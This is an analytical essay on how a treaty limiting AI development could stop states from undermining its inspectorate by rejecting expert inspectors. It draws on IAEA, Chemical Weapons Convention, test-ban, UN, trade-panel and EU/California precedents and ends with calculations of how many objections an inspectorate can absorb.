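# How a treaty could stop states from weakening an AI inspectorate by rejecting its inspectors

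## How states accept and reject treaty inspectors

An inspectorate is the body of inspectors that a treaty organisation employs to check whether states comply with the treaty. Inspectors travel to the inspected state, where they measure materials, audit records, test instruments and question staff. They report to the organisation's secretariat, a permanent staff under a director-general. A governing body, usually a council or board of member states, oversees the secretariat's work and decides disputes.

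After the organisation hires an inspector, a second step, called designation, authorises that person by name to work in a particular state. Arms control treaties usually let the state respond with an objection, a formal refusal of that person. A state can therefore weaken inspections without breaking any rule by rejecting the most expert inspectors and admitting the rest. The inspections still go ahead on schedule, but the people carrying them out are less likely to notice a violation.

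Any treaty that limited AI development and sent inspectors to check compliance would face the same problem. Few people have the skills these inspectors would need, so each rejection could do more damage than it does in older inspection regimes. No treaty inspectorate for AI is known to exist, so the evidence on how to protect one comes mostly from nuclear, chemical and other inspections, and from draft AI treaties that researchers have published.

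### The IAEA procedure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Its procedure for placing inspectors dates from its first years, and the Director General described it to member states in a 1961 memorandum, *The Agency's Inspectorate*. The Director General hires inspectors as agency staff after the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body, approves the applications he recommends. They are designated later, separately for each state, through steps set out in an annex to the memorandum.

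The Director General first writes to the state with the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, and a written certificate of the person's relevant qualifications. The state may ask for consultations, and has 30 days to reply whether it accepts. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector and notifies the state, which must then grant any necessary visa "as speedily as possible". If the state objects, the Director General must propose one or more alternatives, and the process begins again. The state may also object at any time after the designation. If a state refuses repeatedly and the Director General believes that its refusals would impede inspections, he may refer the matter to the Board.

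The annex's provisions were not binding in 1961. The Board intended the annex as a guide for negotiators, and a provision takes legal effect only when an agreement with a particular state includes it.

The procedure reached far more states after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The Board asked the Director General to base the negotiations on a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 says the agency "shall secure the consent of the State" to each designation. The rest of the rule follows the older annex closely. If a state objects, the agency must propose an alternative, and the Director General refers repeated refusals that would impede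 inspections to the Board. Paragraph 85 keeps the 30-day period. It also lets a state request the withdrawal of an inspector's existing designation, and the Director General must immediately inform the state once the withdrawal has taken place.

Some of these rules help a state that wants to obstruct inspections. INFCIRC/153 requires a state to answer within 30 days whether it accepts a proposed inspector, but has no provision for a state that doesn't answer. The Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted, so on a plain reading, a state can keep an inspector out by not replying. Under a rule of deemed acceptance, an inspector would instead count as accepted unless the state objected within a fixed time.

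The state's objection is peremptory, meaning that it doesn't have to give a reason. An objection for cause, by contrast, succeeds only on recognised grounds such as a conflict of interest. The state can object any number of times, and the only check on a long series of objections is the Director General's judgement that it is time for referral. If a state takes the full 30 days to refuse each of three candidates, about three months pass before it receives a fourth name, even though it has met every deadline.

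The rules on notice also help a state that wants to reject inspectors. For most routine inspections, the IAEA must give at least a week's notice, or at least 24 hours at plants that handle the more sensitive materials, and the notice must include the inspectors' names. Because a state may object to an inspector at any time, it can in principle wait for the names before objecting. The agency may carry out some routine inspections without notice, which limits this tactic but doesn't remove the state's right to object.

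One provision guards against delay. When an agreement enters into force, the IAEA has to check the state's first declaration of its nuclear material, and a delay at that point would affect everything after it. The parties should therefore complete the designation of inspectors for this stage within 30 days if possible. If that looks impossible, the agency designates inspectors "on a temporary basis". The text does not make clear whether the state could still refuse a temporary inspector under the general consent rule. The drafters evidently saw that a consent procedure can stall an inspection, but they provided for temporary inspectors only at this first stage and not for the routine inspections that follow.

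### Why a state objects

A state with nothing to hide may have good reason to refuse a particular inspector. Inspectors need access to sites and records, and they inevitably learn things unrelated to compliance. INFCIRC/153 lets states limit what inspectors see. A state can ask them to read its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. It can ask for a separate accounting zone around a process step that involves commercial secrets. It can also send officials to accompany the inspectors, as long as the officials don't delay them. The right to object also gives the state some control over who sees its information. A government worried about a rival's nuclear industry could reject inspectors from that country, because the Director General's letter gives each candidate's nationality.

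Secrets would be a larger worry in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of its proposal. Under the draft, a state would have to report each medium-sized training run (the computation that produces an AI model) before it starts, and open all the training code and data to review. Officials would view the data under supervision, with their access logged, and inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the building. These rules would protect files much better than ideas, because an engineer who has read a competitor's training code can remember a useful method without copying any of it. A government could therefore have an honest reason to prefer an inspector who would not recognise the method.

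The certificate of qualifications sent with each proposal assures the state that the candidate is competent, but it also shows a cheating state which candidates are the most competent. That state can refuse a specialist whose scarce skill the inspection needs and accept generalists instead. Iran has used this right of refusal against IAEA inspectors.

A state may reject an inspector to hide cheating or to protect its secrets. These motives are hard to tell apart because both lead states to reject the same people. An inspector who understands a data centre well enough to recognise a disguised training run also understands it well enough to learn its owner's secrets. Requiring states to give reasons would therefore help less than one might expect, because a cheating state would also cite the need to protect secrets, which would be true but incomplete. A pattern of refusals is better evidence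 than a single refusal. If a state refuses every expert in one technique but accepts their less qualified compatriots, nationality cannot be the explanation. The state can still reply that those experts pose the greatest risk to its secrets. Probably no rule can reliably distinguish the two kinds of objection, so it is more promising to limit the harm an objection can do, whatever its motive.

The harm done by a rejection depends largely on who is available as a replacement. The IAEA's remedy, which is to propose someone else, works well if the second candidate is about as good as the first. That may not hold for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate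 would have to compete for staff with the industry it inspects, whereas older inspectorates recruit from fields where private employers offer fewer alternatives. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff between them, and that the group critical to the most advanced work probably numbers in the hundreds. These figures are only a rough guide to the shortage, because they cover people who build AI models and an inspectorate would also want experts in chips, networks and data-centre engineering. But if a secretariat has only three people who can do a certain job, a state can block that work by rejecting all three.

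### Who does the inspecting

Under many treaties, the parties inspect each other instead of relying on an inspectorate like the IAEA's. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years.

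*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) shows how common each model is. It sorts the 99 verification mechanisms in a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 by who inspects and by whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral. The parties' own inspectors carry out inspections in 58 of the 61 bilateral cases (95%), compared with 53% of the multilateral cases. A body set up by the treaty inspects in another 26% of multilateral cases, and an existing outside organisation in the remaining 21%. The paper came out of an online research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with the database, which belongs to Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, the sprint's host.

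Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked from the same data, combine the last two groups and find institutional inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral mechanisms and 4.9% of bilateral ones. Their explanation is that two states can manage mutual inspections, but a treaty with many members would need hundreds of such arrangements, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

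The numbers deserve some caution because the 99 mechanisms are not independent choices. They come from 31 agreements according to one write-up and 33 according to the other, so a typical agreement supplies about three. Neither team counted how often the inspected state could refuse an individual inspector. Still, the contrast between two-party and many-party agreements is too large for a miscount of two treaties to explain.

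Neither team discusses how the choice between bilateral and institutional inspectors affects objections. When two states inspect each other, a state that rejects its partner's best inspectors can expect the same treatment when it sends its own. A secretariat cannot retaliate by rejecting inspectors, because it has no missile factories or data centres for anyone to inspect. A multilateral AI treaty with institutional inspectors would therefore lose a restraint that the bilateral model provides automatically, and would need written rules to replace it.

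The loss would matter most in challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. Thirteen is a small sample, but a state also has the most reason to keep a specialist away when it is suspected of cheating, and that is when a secretariat has the least time for weeks of correspondence about names.

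Both teams favour a multilateral inspectorate in the long run. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments while laying the institutional groundwork. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, but they leave aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to one.

### The inspectorate in a draft AI treaty

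Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have drafted treaty articles in two versions. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is the paper by Scher and colleagues, who work in MIRI's technical governance team.

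The web version would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties, an Executive Council as governing body, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. Its inspectors would spend most of their time on computer chips. Every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous verification. The secretariat could use on-site inspectors, remote monitoring by cameras and sensors, and hardware-based verification, in which devices or functions in or around the chips check how their owner uses them. Other staff would interview AI researchers and work as embedded auditors in high-risk organisations.

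Article III, on the agency, and Article VII, on the verification of chip use, have no rule on designating inspectors or objecting to them. Article X, on challenge inspections, does have one, and it lets the inspected state reject any inspector. The team consists of agency officials, and both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve each of them. The agency is to work with the parties to maintain lists of approved inspectors for this purpose.

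The article has no procedure for resolving a disagreement over the inspection team. Once the agency calls for a challenge inspection, the state must grant access to the site within 24 hours, but it has no deadline for approving the team. It may withhold approval any number of times without giving a reason, and the article provides neither a substitute team nor a way to refer the dispute to the Executive Council. Even the IAEA's 1961 rules went further, by requiring that an alternative be proposed and allowing referral to the Board. A list that both states had approved in advance would solve the problem if it contained enough specialists and neither state could remove names after a dispute began. The draft has no provision for either condition.

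The drafters call their text illustrative, say they are not well versed in international law, and expect annexes and later negotiation to settle many details. The NPT did not contain the IAEA's inspection procedures either; they came afterwards, in agreements with individual states.

In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would initially make up the whole Executive Council. The parties would do much of the inspecting themselves, coordinated by a technical body. This is closer to the bilateral model in the Uppsala data and might bring some mutual restraint. Challenge teams would still need double approval, again with no fallback. Foreign inspectors might also have less physical access to the most sensitive sites, with more of the checking done by automated methods.

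Another article of that version handles refusal differently. A training run above a certain size could not start until inspectors representing the United States and China, present at the facility, had approved it in writing. A state that kept those inspectors out would delay its own project. Refusing inspectors for a challenge inspection carries no such penalty, because it delays the inspectors instead, and the state that refused them may benefit.

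## Standing rosters of pre-approved inspectors

Rejecting an inspector helps a cheating state most just before an inspection. By then the state knows which site the inspectors want to see and which skills would expose its cheating, and any delay gives it time to clear the site. Under a standing roster, the state approves or rejects each candidate months or years earlier, usually without knowing what the organisation will later want to inspect. The secretariat then picks its teams from the people the state has already accepted.

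A state can still reject specialists at the earlier stage, but it has to guess which of them will matter. It may not be under suspicion at that point, and a run of odd refusals could make others suspicious. The benefit to the organisation depends on details of timing, which the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out more fully than the IAEA's procedure does.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's list

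The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the Convention's rules on inspectors, which open Part II of the Verification Annex. Paragraph 1 gave the OPCW's secretariat 30 days from the Convention's entry into force to send every member state the names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience of its proposed inspectors. The IAEA proposes inspectors to one state at a time, but the OPCW's list goes to every member state, so its secretariat can compare the replies. If one state refuses an inspector whom all the others accept, the refusal probably isn't due to a problem with the inspector.

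Under the rule of deemed acceptance in paragraph 2, each state must acknowledge the list immediately, and anyone it does not object to in writing within the next 30 days counts as designated. A state therefore can't keep an inspector out by staying silent, though it apparently can under the IAEA's standard agreement. The rule has a small gap because the 30 days start when the state acknowledges the list, not when the list arrives. A state that never acknowledged the list would breach the Convention, but it could argue that its time to object had not begun. A drafter could close the gap by counting from the day the secretariat sends the list.

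A state can still reject an inspector without giving a reason, and the paragraph sets no limit on how many it rejects. A rejected inspector may not work on the state's territory or anywhere else under its control, and the secretariat proposes further names as necessary. But the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, notes that the inspector can still inspect any state that has accepted them. One hostile government therefore can't end an inspector's career, and the organisation keeps the specialist on its staff.

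Paragraph 3 reserves verification work for designated inspectors and their assistants. This protects states from unexpected additions to a team, such as an unvetted intelligence officer. It also prevents the secretariat from calling in an outside expert when an inspection turns up something its own staff don't understand. The expert would first have to join the list, and under paragraph 8 every addition goes through the same procedure as the original names. That could be a serious handicap in AI, where the best person to explain a new training method might be one of the few who developed it.

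The Convention, like the IAEA's rules, lets a state object to an inspector it has already accepted. Under paragraph 4, the objection takes effect 30 days after the secretariat receives it. Under paragraph 5, once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone named on the team. Suppose a state learns on 1 March that a rival has become suspicious, and that day it objects to the OPCW's best analyst of nerve-agent residues. The objection takes effect on 31 March. If the Director-General gives notice on 10 March of an inspection with the analyst on the team, the state has to admit them because they are still designated. The notice includes the inspectors' names, so the state learns who is coming just as it loses the right to object, whereas in a routine IAEA inspection it receives the names while it can still object. According to the American commentary, paragraph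 5 is meant to prevent a state from using objections to delay or hinder an inspection.

These two rules work against a state that reacts to suspicion, but not against one that plans ahead. A government that intends to start a banned programme next year can object to the relevant specialists now, and the 30-day delay will not hinder it. The annex is also unclear about objections already pending when notice of an inspection is given. Paragraph 5 bars the state from seeking a removal after the notice, but does not mention earlier objections. One made three weeks before the notice would take effect about nine days after it, possibly while the inspector is still at the site. An AI treaty could settle this with one sentence suspending all pending objections until the inspection ends.

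Paragraph 6 requires each state to accept enough inspectors, after any objections, to allow for their availability and rotation. According to the American commentary, it prohibits a state from using refusals to interfere with inspections, "without imposing specific numerical constraints". A bigger weakness than the missing number is that the paragraph covers how many inspectors a state accepts but not what skills they have. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A state could accept 95 of them, refuse the only five who could analyse a certain class of chemical, and still leave plenty of people for rotation. The Director-General would then have to rely on a separate paragraph, which sends refusals that hamper the organisation's work to the OPCW's Executive Council.

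Under a less familiar rule in paragraph 9, when one member state has a facility on another's territory, both must accept the inspectors. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a state that kept its chips in data centres abroad would give a second government the power to refuse inspectors. A state that wanted to shield a project could choose a friendly host, and the two governments could divide the refusals between them so that neither state's refusals looked suspicious. The secretariat would have to judge the combined effect of both states' refusals on each site instead of judging each state's record separately.

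### Rosters that governments fill

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for inspections after a suspected nuclear explosion. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, so no real dispute has tested its roster. Its protocol (CTBTO 2023) closely follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under both treaties, a state is deemed to accept an inspector unless it objects within 30 days, later objections take effect after 30 days, and a state cannot remove anyone from the roster after it receives notice of an inspection.

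The OPCW's secretariat proposes all the chemical inspectors, but under the test ban treaty member states also nominate people, alongside the staff whom the Director-General puts forward. This widens the supply, because an expert could keep a job at home and join a team when needed. When a state objects to an inspector it had already accepted, the secretariat must inform both that state and the one that nominated the inspector. The nominating state could then retaliate by objecting to the other's nominees. This restores some of the mutual restraint that exists when two states inspect each other, and that a secretariat with its own staff lacks. But governments may also nominate people for their loyalty. The protocol requires nominations to be based on relevant expertise and experience, and the secretariat must train everyone on the list, but each member state judges the expertise of its own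 candidates.

The Director-General chooses each team of up to 40 people from the list, and may not include nationals of the inspected state or of the state that requested the inspection. This removes one obvious good-faith objection, that an inspector comes from the accuser's country. In AI, the same rule would make it harder to find qualified inspectors. If the United States requested an inspection of a Chinese data centre, or China of an American one, the team could include neither Americans nor Chinese, although most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries. A treaty with this rule would need a roster with enough specialists from other countries.

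The United Nations keeps a much larger list for investigating reported uses of chemical or biological weapons. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to compile lists of experts, provided by member states, whom he could send at short notice. He can open an investigation and send a team without a Security Council decision, according to PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute. The list grew slowly. When the Secretary-General wrote to all member states for names in March 1988, he received 21 replies, according to the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that by July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories.

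The 1987 resolution lets the Secretary-General appoint the investigators and gives states no procedure for striking out a name. But the guidelines that a group of experts wrote for the mechanism in 1989 only recommend that states grant an investigation team rapid access, and they leave acceptance to the discretion of the state concerned. A government that dislikes the team can therefore decline the whole investigation. The Secretary-General has a free choice of experts from the UN roster because the states that supply the experts have not bound themselves to admit them. The roster is a useful model for finding and organising experts, but it provides little evidence that a treaty could take away the right to object and still bind states to accept inspections.

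The roster also takes a lot of upkeep. In April 2026 the disarmament office asked everyone on it to update their qualifications, experience and contact details, so that it could look for missing specialisms. It held introductory sessions in June, which 126 people attended online, and in July it ran a basic training course in Johannesburg for 16 experts from 11 countries, the seventh such course since 2022. If the others were about the same size, roughly 110 people have taken one, or about a sixth of the qualified experts. Experts also need a medical examination and some security training before deployment, according to UNODA's *Information to be provided by Member States when proposing experts*. A roster can therefore list several times as many people as are ready to deploy immediately, and a state's objections should be measured against the smaller group.

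### AI expert lists in Europe and California

No treaty has a roster of AI inspectors, but two governments have recently begun to organise lists of people who can examine AI systems. The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The panel advises on risks and on how to evaluate models, and it can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous one. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the panel's experts may also evaluate models themselves.

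The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for joining the panel. Experts apply through an open call, and the Commission appoints up to 60 for renewable two-year terms. The panel must include at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries, which leaves at most 12 of 60 places for everyone else, including Americans, Britons and Chinese. A treaty organisation would face similar pressure to spread places among its members, even if expertise was not spread the same way.

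The regulation's rules on membership and task assignment give AI companies and national governments no right to reject an expert. The Commission decides whether an expert has a conflict of interest or raises security concerns, and it may dismiss one who no longer meets the conditions. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a dismissed member. A treaty secretariat could adapt this by sending states its reserve list together with the main list. States would then have the same 30 days to object to names on either list, and rejecting an inspector would not start a new objection period.

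Filling the panel for a two-year term took almost a year, even though no state had the right to object. The call opened in June 2025 and closed in September, and the appointments came on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

California has taken a different approach. A law signed in September 2026, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of an AI system's compliance with state law. People and firms register by paying a fee and filing their business details, any certifications, the laws under which they work and their operating procedure. They don't have to pass an entrance examination, and the registry must state that a listing is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct.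 The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but must first give written notice and a chance to put things right or contest the decision. CIO Dive reported that the governor also signed a companion law, SB 813, on how third-party organisations can assess AI models.

An AI company in California cannot veto a name on the registry, but it may be able to hire a different auditor if it finds one too thorough, because the law treats audits as a service that auditors sell. A treaty roster avoids this weakness as long as the secretariat chooses the team. In both places, though, a government keeps the list and applies it to companies under its own authority, and it can fine or prosecute a company that refuses access. A treaty organisation has no such authority over a state, which is why states can demand a right to object.

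### Finding people for the list

States would have little need to reject inspectors if the roster were empty or mediocre. The main difficulty in recruiting good inspectors is pay. Senior engineers in advanced AI earn between about four and nearly forty times as much as today's inspectors, according to figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Paying everyone $500,000 a year would cost an inspectorate of 100 people, about the size of the OPCW's, $50 million a year in salaries, compared with $8 million to $13 million at today's rates. The difference is small for governments willing to restrict a technology this valuable. It may be harder to persuade member states to pay inspectors several times as much as other international officials.

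The OPCW has made its own shortage worse by limiting most careers to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. They do not discuss it, but the limit also gives member states more chances to object to inspectors. If 100 inspectors each serve seven years, about 14 leave every year, and each member state can refuse any of the replacements. A state that has already accepted a good specialist can wait for that person's term to end and refuse the successor.

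Part-time experts would ease the shortage. The UN's experts are on call, and the EU pays panel members only for particular tasks. But somebody who inspects for a few weeks a year needs another job, and in AI the most relevant jobs are at the companies under inspection or their competitors. The EU rules bar panel members from being employees of an AI provider during their term, and from having any contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare interests that could compromise them, including those of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. In California, an audit firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company being audited in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but the statute does not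 forbid taking one as soon as the audit ends.

That last gap would be a more serious problem for a treaty organisation than it is for California. An inspector who earns $100,000 and hopes to join the inspected company for five times as much has a reason to be lenient. The state would not screen out such a person, because it would have no reason to object. Banning inspectors from working for inspected companies for some years after they leave would help, but it would make recruitment even harder.

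Bans on past employment can also leave inspectors with outdated knowledge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an inspector who had to spend a year away from the industry first would miss between half a cycle and two cycles. A sensible compromise would bar inspectors from inspecting their own former employer for a fixed period but let them inspect others at once. Even then, a state could reasonably fear that an engineer who had recently left a foreign rival still had friends there. Clear rules on conflicts of interest would at least let the secretariat remove such people before it circulated the list, and a state that objected to the remaining names would have one fewer honest reason for doing so.

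### When a state blocks the list itself

The main objection to rosters is that they only move the veto from individual inspectors to the list itself. If states must agree on the list, an obstructive state can withhold its agreement and leave the inspectorate with no one to send. Two cases from trade law show that this can happen, although those lists were of people who judge disputes, not inspectors.

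The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, provided in Chapter 20 for panels to decide disputes between Canada, Mexico and the United States. Article 2009 called for a roster of up to 30 panellists, appointed by consensus, but for most of the agreement's life the three governments had no agreed roster. Two other safeguards could not work without one. If a government failed to choose its panellists, Article 2011 required them to be chosen by lot from the roster. The same article allowed peremptory objections only to people who were not on the roster, so without a roster governments could object to anyone. In 2000 Mexico requested a panel on access to the American sugar market. It complained that the United States would not appoint panellists, and no panel ever heard the case. Chapter 20 panels decided only three disputes, the last in 2001.

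The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, started with all its seats filled but later had no members. It had seven members with four-year terms, three of whom sat on each case, and the WTO's members appointed them by consensus. The United States, which argued that the body had exceeded its powers, blocked new appointments until only one member remained in December 2019. That member's term ended in November 2020. A government that lost a case could now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. The United States used its veto to press for changes to the institution, not to keep out a particular judge, and a state in an AI treaty could hold up a list of inspectors for the same kind of reason.

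Both failures were possible because appointments required consensus, so one government could block an appointment for everybody by doing nothing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can refuse an inspector only for itself, and the inspector is accepted if the state does nothing. The trade cases are therefore strong evidence against a roster that the parties must jointly approve, but much weaker evidence against the OPCW's kind of list. MIRI's web draft, which requires double approval of challenge inspectors, is closer to the trade model.

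The usual fix is to appoint people by default when governments can't agree. At the WTO, if two governments do not agree within 20 days on the panellists who will hear their dispute before any appeal, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. These panels went on hearing cases after the Appellate Body had stopped. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, has a default for the whole roster. Each government names up to ten people, and if the three could not reach consensus within a month of the agreement's entry into force, the roster would consist of everyone they had named. Panels under the new agreement had decided five disputes by the end of 2024, compared with three in NAFTA's 26 years. Governments bring disputes for many reasons, so the roster doesn't explain the whole increase, but a government can no longer easily avoid a panel by blocking appointments.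 In an AI treaty, the list proposed by the inspectorate's director-general could take effect on a fixed date unless the governing body voted to reject it, and each state would keep its separate right to refuse inspectors for itself.

A default for new appointments does not help if existing appointments expire first. The North American roster stays in force for at least three years or until the governments agree on a new one, so existing members stay on if the governments delay. The WTO Appellate Body's own working procedures similarly let departing members finish appeals they had begun, but the United States objected that only the member states could extend anyone's service. To avoid that objection, the treaty itself should say that a specialist remains designated until a successor with the same skill has been accepted. An organisation that limits staff to seven years would have to exempt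 these specialists, and some AI specialists would fall behind the field while waiting to be replaced.

If the secretariat chooses inspectors from the roster, a state may accuse it of picking hostile ones or press it to pick friendly ones. Drawing names by lot removes that choice, but a simple draw can leave a team without the specialists an AI inspection needs. Suppose a roster has 40 people, four of whom can recognise a disguised training run, and five are drawn at random. The chance that the team includes none of the four is 57%, and it rises to 75% if the state has already refused two of them. The secretariat should therefore divide the roster by skill and draw from each group separately. This works only while every group still has people in it, and a state that may object without limit can empty the smallest group first.

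## Limits on the number of objections

A limit on objections would stop a state from rejecting every specialist on a roster, but it would protect the inspectorate only if it is no higher than the number of specialists the inspectorate can lose and still carry out inspections. That number depends on how many people have each skill and on how the secretariat forms its teams, and it may be small even when the roster is long.

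### How many objections an inspectorate can absorb

Suppose a roster has 60 inspectors, 12 of whom can recognise a disguised training run, and the secretariat draws teams of six at random. The chance that a team includes at least one of these specialists is

P = 1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N − x, k)

where N is the length of the roster, s is the number of specialists on it before any objections, x is the number of specialists the state rejects, and k is the size of a team. C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k people one can choose from n. The fraction is the chance of drawing a team with no specialist. When a state rejects only specialists, the top of the fraction stays the same, because all 48 generalists are still on the roster. The bottom shrinks because fewer people remain in total, so a team of generalists becomes more likely.

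| Specialists rejected | Specialists left | Chance that a random team includes one | Specialist days available per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 75% | 600 |
| 4 | 8 | 62% | 400 |
| 5 | 7 | 58% | 350 |
| 8 | 4 | 40% | 200 |
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the state instead rejected 12 people at random, the chance would stay at 75%, because removing people at random and then drawing a team at random gives the same odds as drawing from the full roster. Twelve objections can therefore leave specialist inspections unaffected or end them completely, depending on whom the state rejects.

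A secretariat can use the same arithmetic to recognise targeting. If a state picked four names at random from this roster, the chance that all four were specialists would be about one in a thousand. Four objections to specialists would therefore be strong evidence that the state was targeting them, though not that it was cheating.

A secretariat can do better by assigning specialists to teams instead of leaving their presence to chance. The constraint is then the specialists' working time. If each of s specialists can spend d days a year in the field, and the year's inspections need W specialist days, the number of specialists the inspectorate can lose is at most

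x = s − W/d

rounded down to a whole number. The table's last column assumes that each specialist can give 50 days. If inspections need 350 specialist days, the inspectorate can lose 12 − 350/50 = 5 specialists and still do all the work. After a sixth objection it has only 300 days, and a seventh of the specialist work goes undone. With five specialists gone, random teams would include a specialist only 58% of the time, whereas assigned teams could still have one wherever the secretariat needed one.

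The inspectorate could cope with at most five objections in a year when nothing goes wrong. But specialists fall ill, and two urgent inspections may come in the same week. If the secretariat keeps two specialists in reserve for such cases, the limit falls to three. The calculation also assumes that all 12 specialists are equally good, which they won't be.

### Forms of limit

A treaty could limit how many inspectors a state is keeping out at any one time. A state at its limit would have to readmit one inspector before it could reject another. The simplest rule, a fixed number of objections a year, would let rejections accumulate. A state allowed three a year could reject all 12 specialists in four years. Even two a year would be too many if inspectors served seven-year terms, as most do at the OPCW. Between one and two of the 12 specialists would leave each year, and the state could reject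 every replacement until none were left.

A limit set as a share of the roster grows with the organisation, so governments would not have to renegotiate it. But a share that sounds modest can cover every inspector with a particular skill. On a roster of 60, a limit of 10% allows six objections, one more than the inspectorate in the example can absorb. A limit of 20% would let the state reject all 12 specialists and still point out that it had accepted four-fifths of the list.

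Separate limits for each skill would address this. In the example, the state could reject up to five of the training-run specialists and a different number of chip experts or auditors, depending on the work each group has to do. For very small groups, the limit might be one or zero. If three people share a skill and each can work 50 days a year, the state can reject one when the year's work takes 100 days and none when it takes 150. An inspector with two scarce skills would belong to both groups, and an objection to that inspector should count against both limits.

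A state might accuse the secretariat of labelling inspectors as specialists to protect them from rejection. The formula discourages such mislabelling, because each person added to a group raises the number the state may reject. Estimating the workload would be a bigger problem, because a secretariat that wanted to allow fewer objections could exaggerate the number of specialist days it needed. The treaty could require the secretariat to base its estimate on the previous year's inspections and publish the calculation.

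Even a limit of one objection per inspection can do a lot of damage, because the state objects after seeing the team. Suppose that the secretariat draws six people at random from the full roster and the state may remove one. Whenever the team has exactly one specialist, the state removes that person. The chance that the team keeps a specialist falls from 75% to 34%, compared with 40% after eight objections made in advance. Drawing a substitute at random from the rest of the roster would raise the 34% only to about 43%. The state also gets a new objection at every inspection, so it can exclude the same outstanding specialist each time.

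The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by barring a state from objecting to members of the team once it has been notified of an inspection, and an AI treaty should do the same. If negotiators insisted on allowing objections at that stage, the secretariat could send at least one more specialist than the state may remove. It could also replace anyone the state removed with someone from the same skill group.

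A treaty could also set a minimum number of inspectors that each state must keep accepting. The Convention requires a sufficient number without giving a figure. In the example, a minimum of seven specialists would have the same effect as a limit of five objections as long as there are 12 specialists in all. The rules have different effects if the number of specialists changes. If resignations leave only nine, a limit of five would let the state reduce them to four, with a combined 200 days, while a minimum of seven would let it reject only two. If recruitment raises the number to 20, a minimum of seven would let the state reject 13, probably including all the best, while a limit of five would still allow only five objections. A treaty could apply both rules and follow whichever allows fewer objections. If the organisation has fewer specialists than the minimum, the state should have to accept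 all of them.

### Limits in trade panels and the Iran deal

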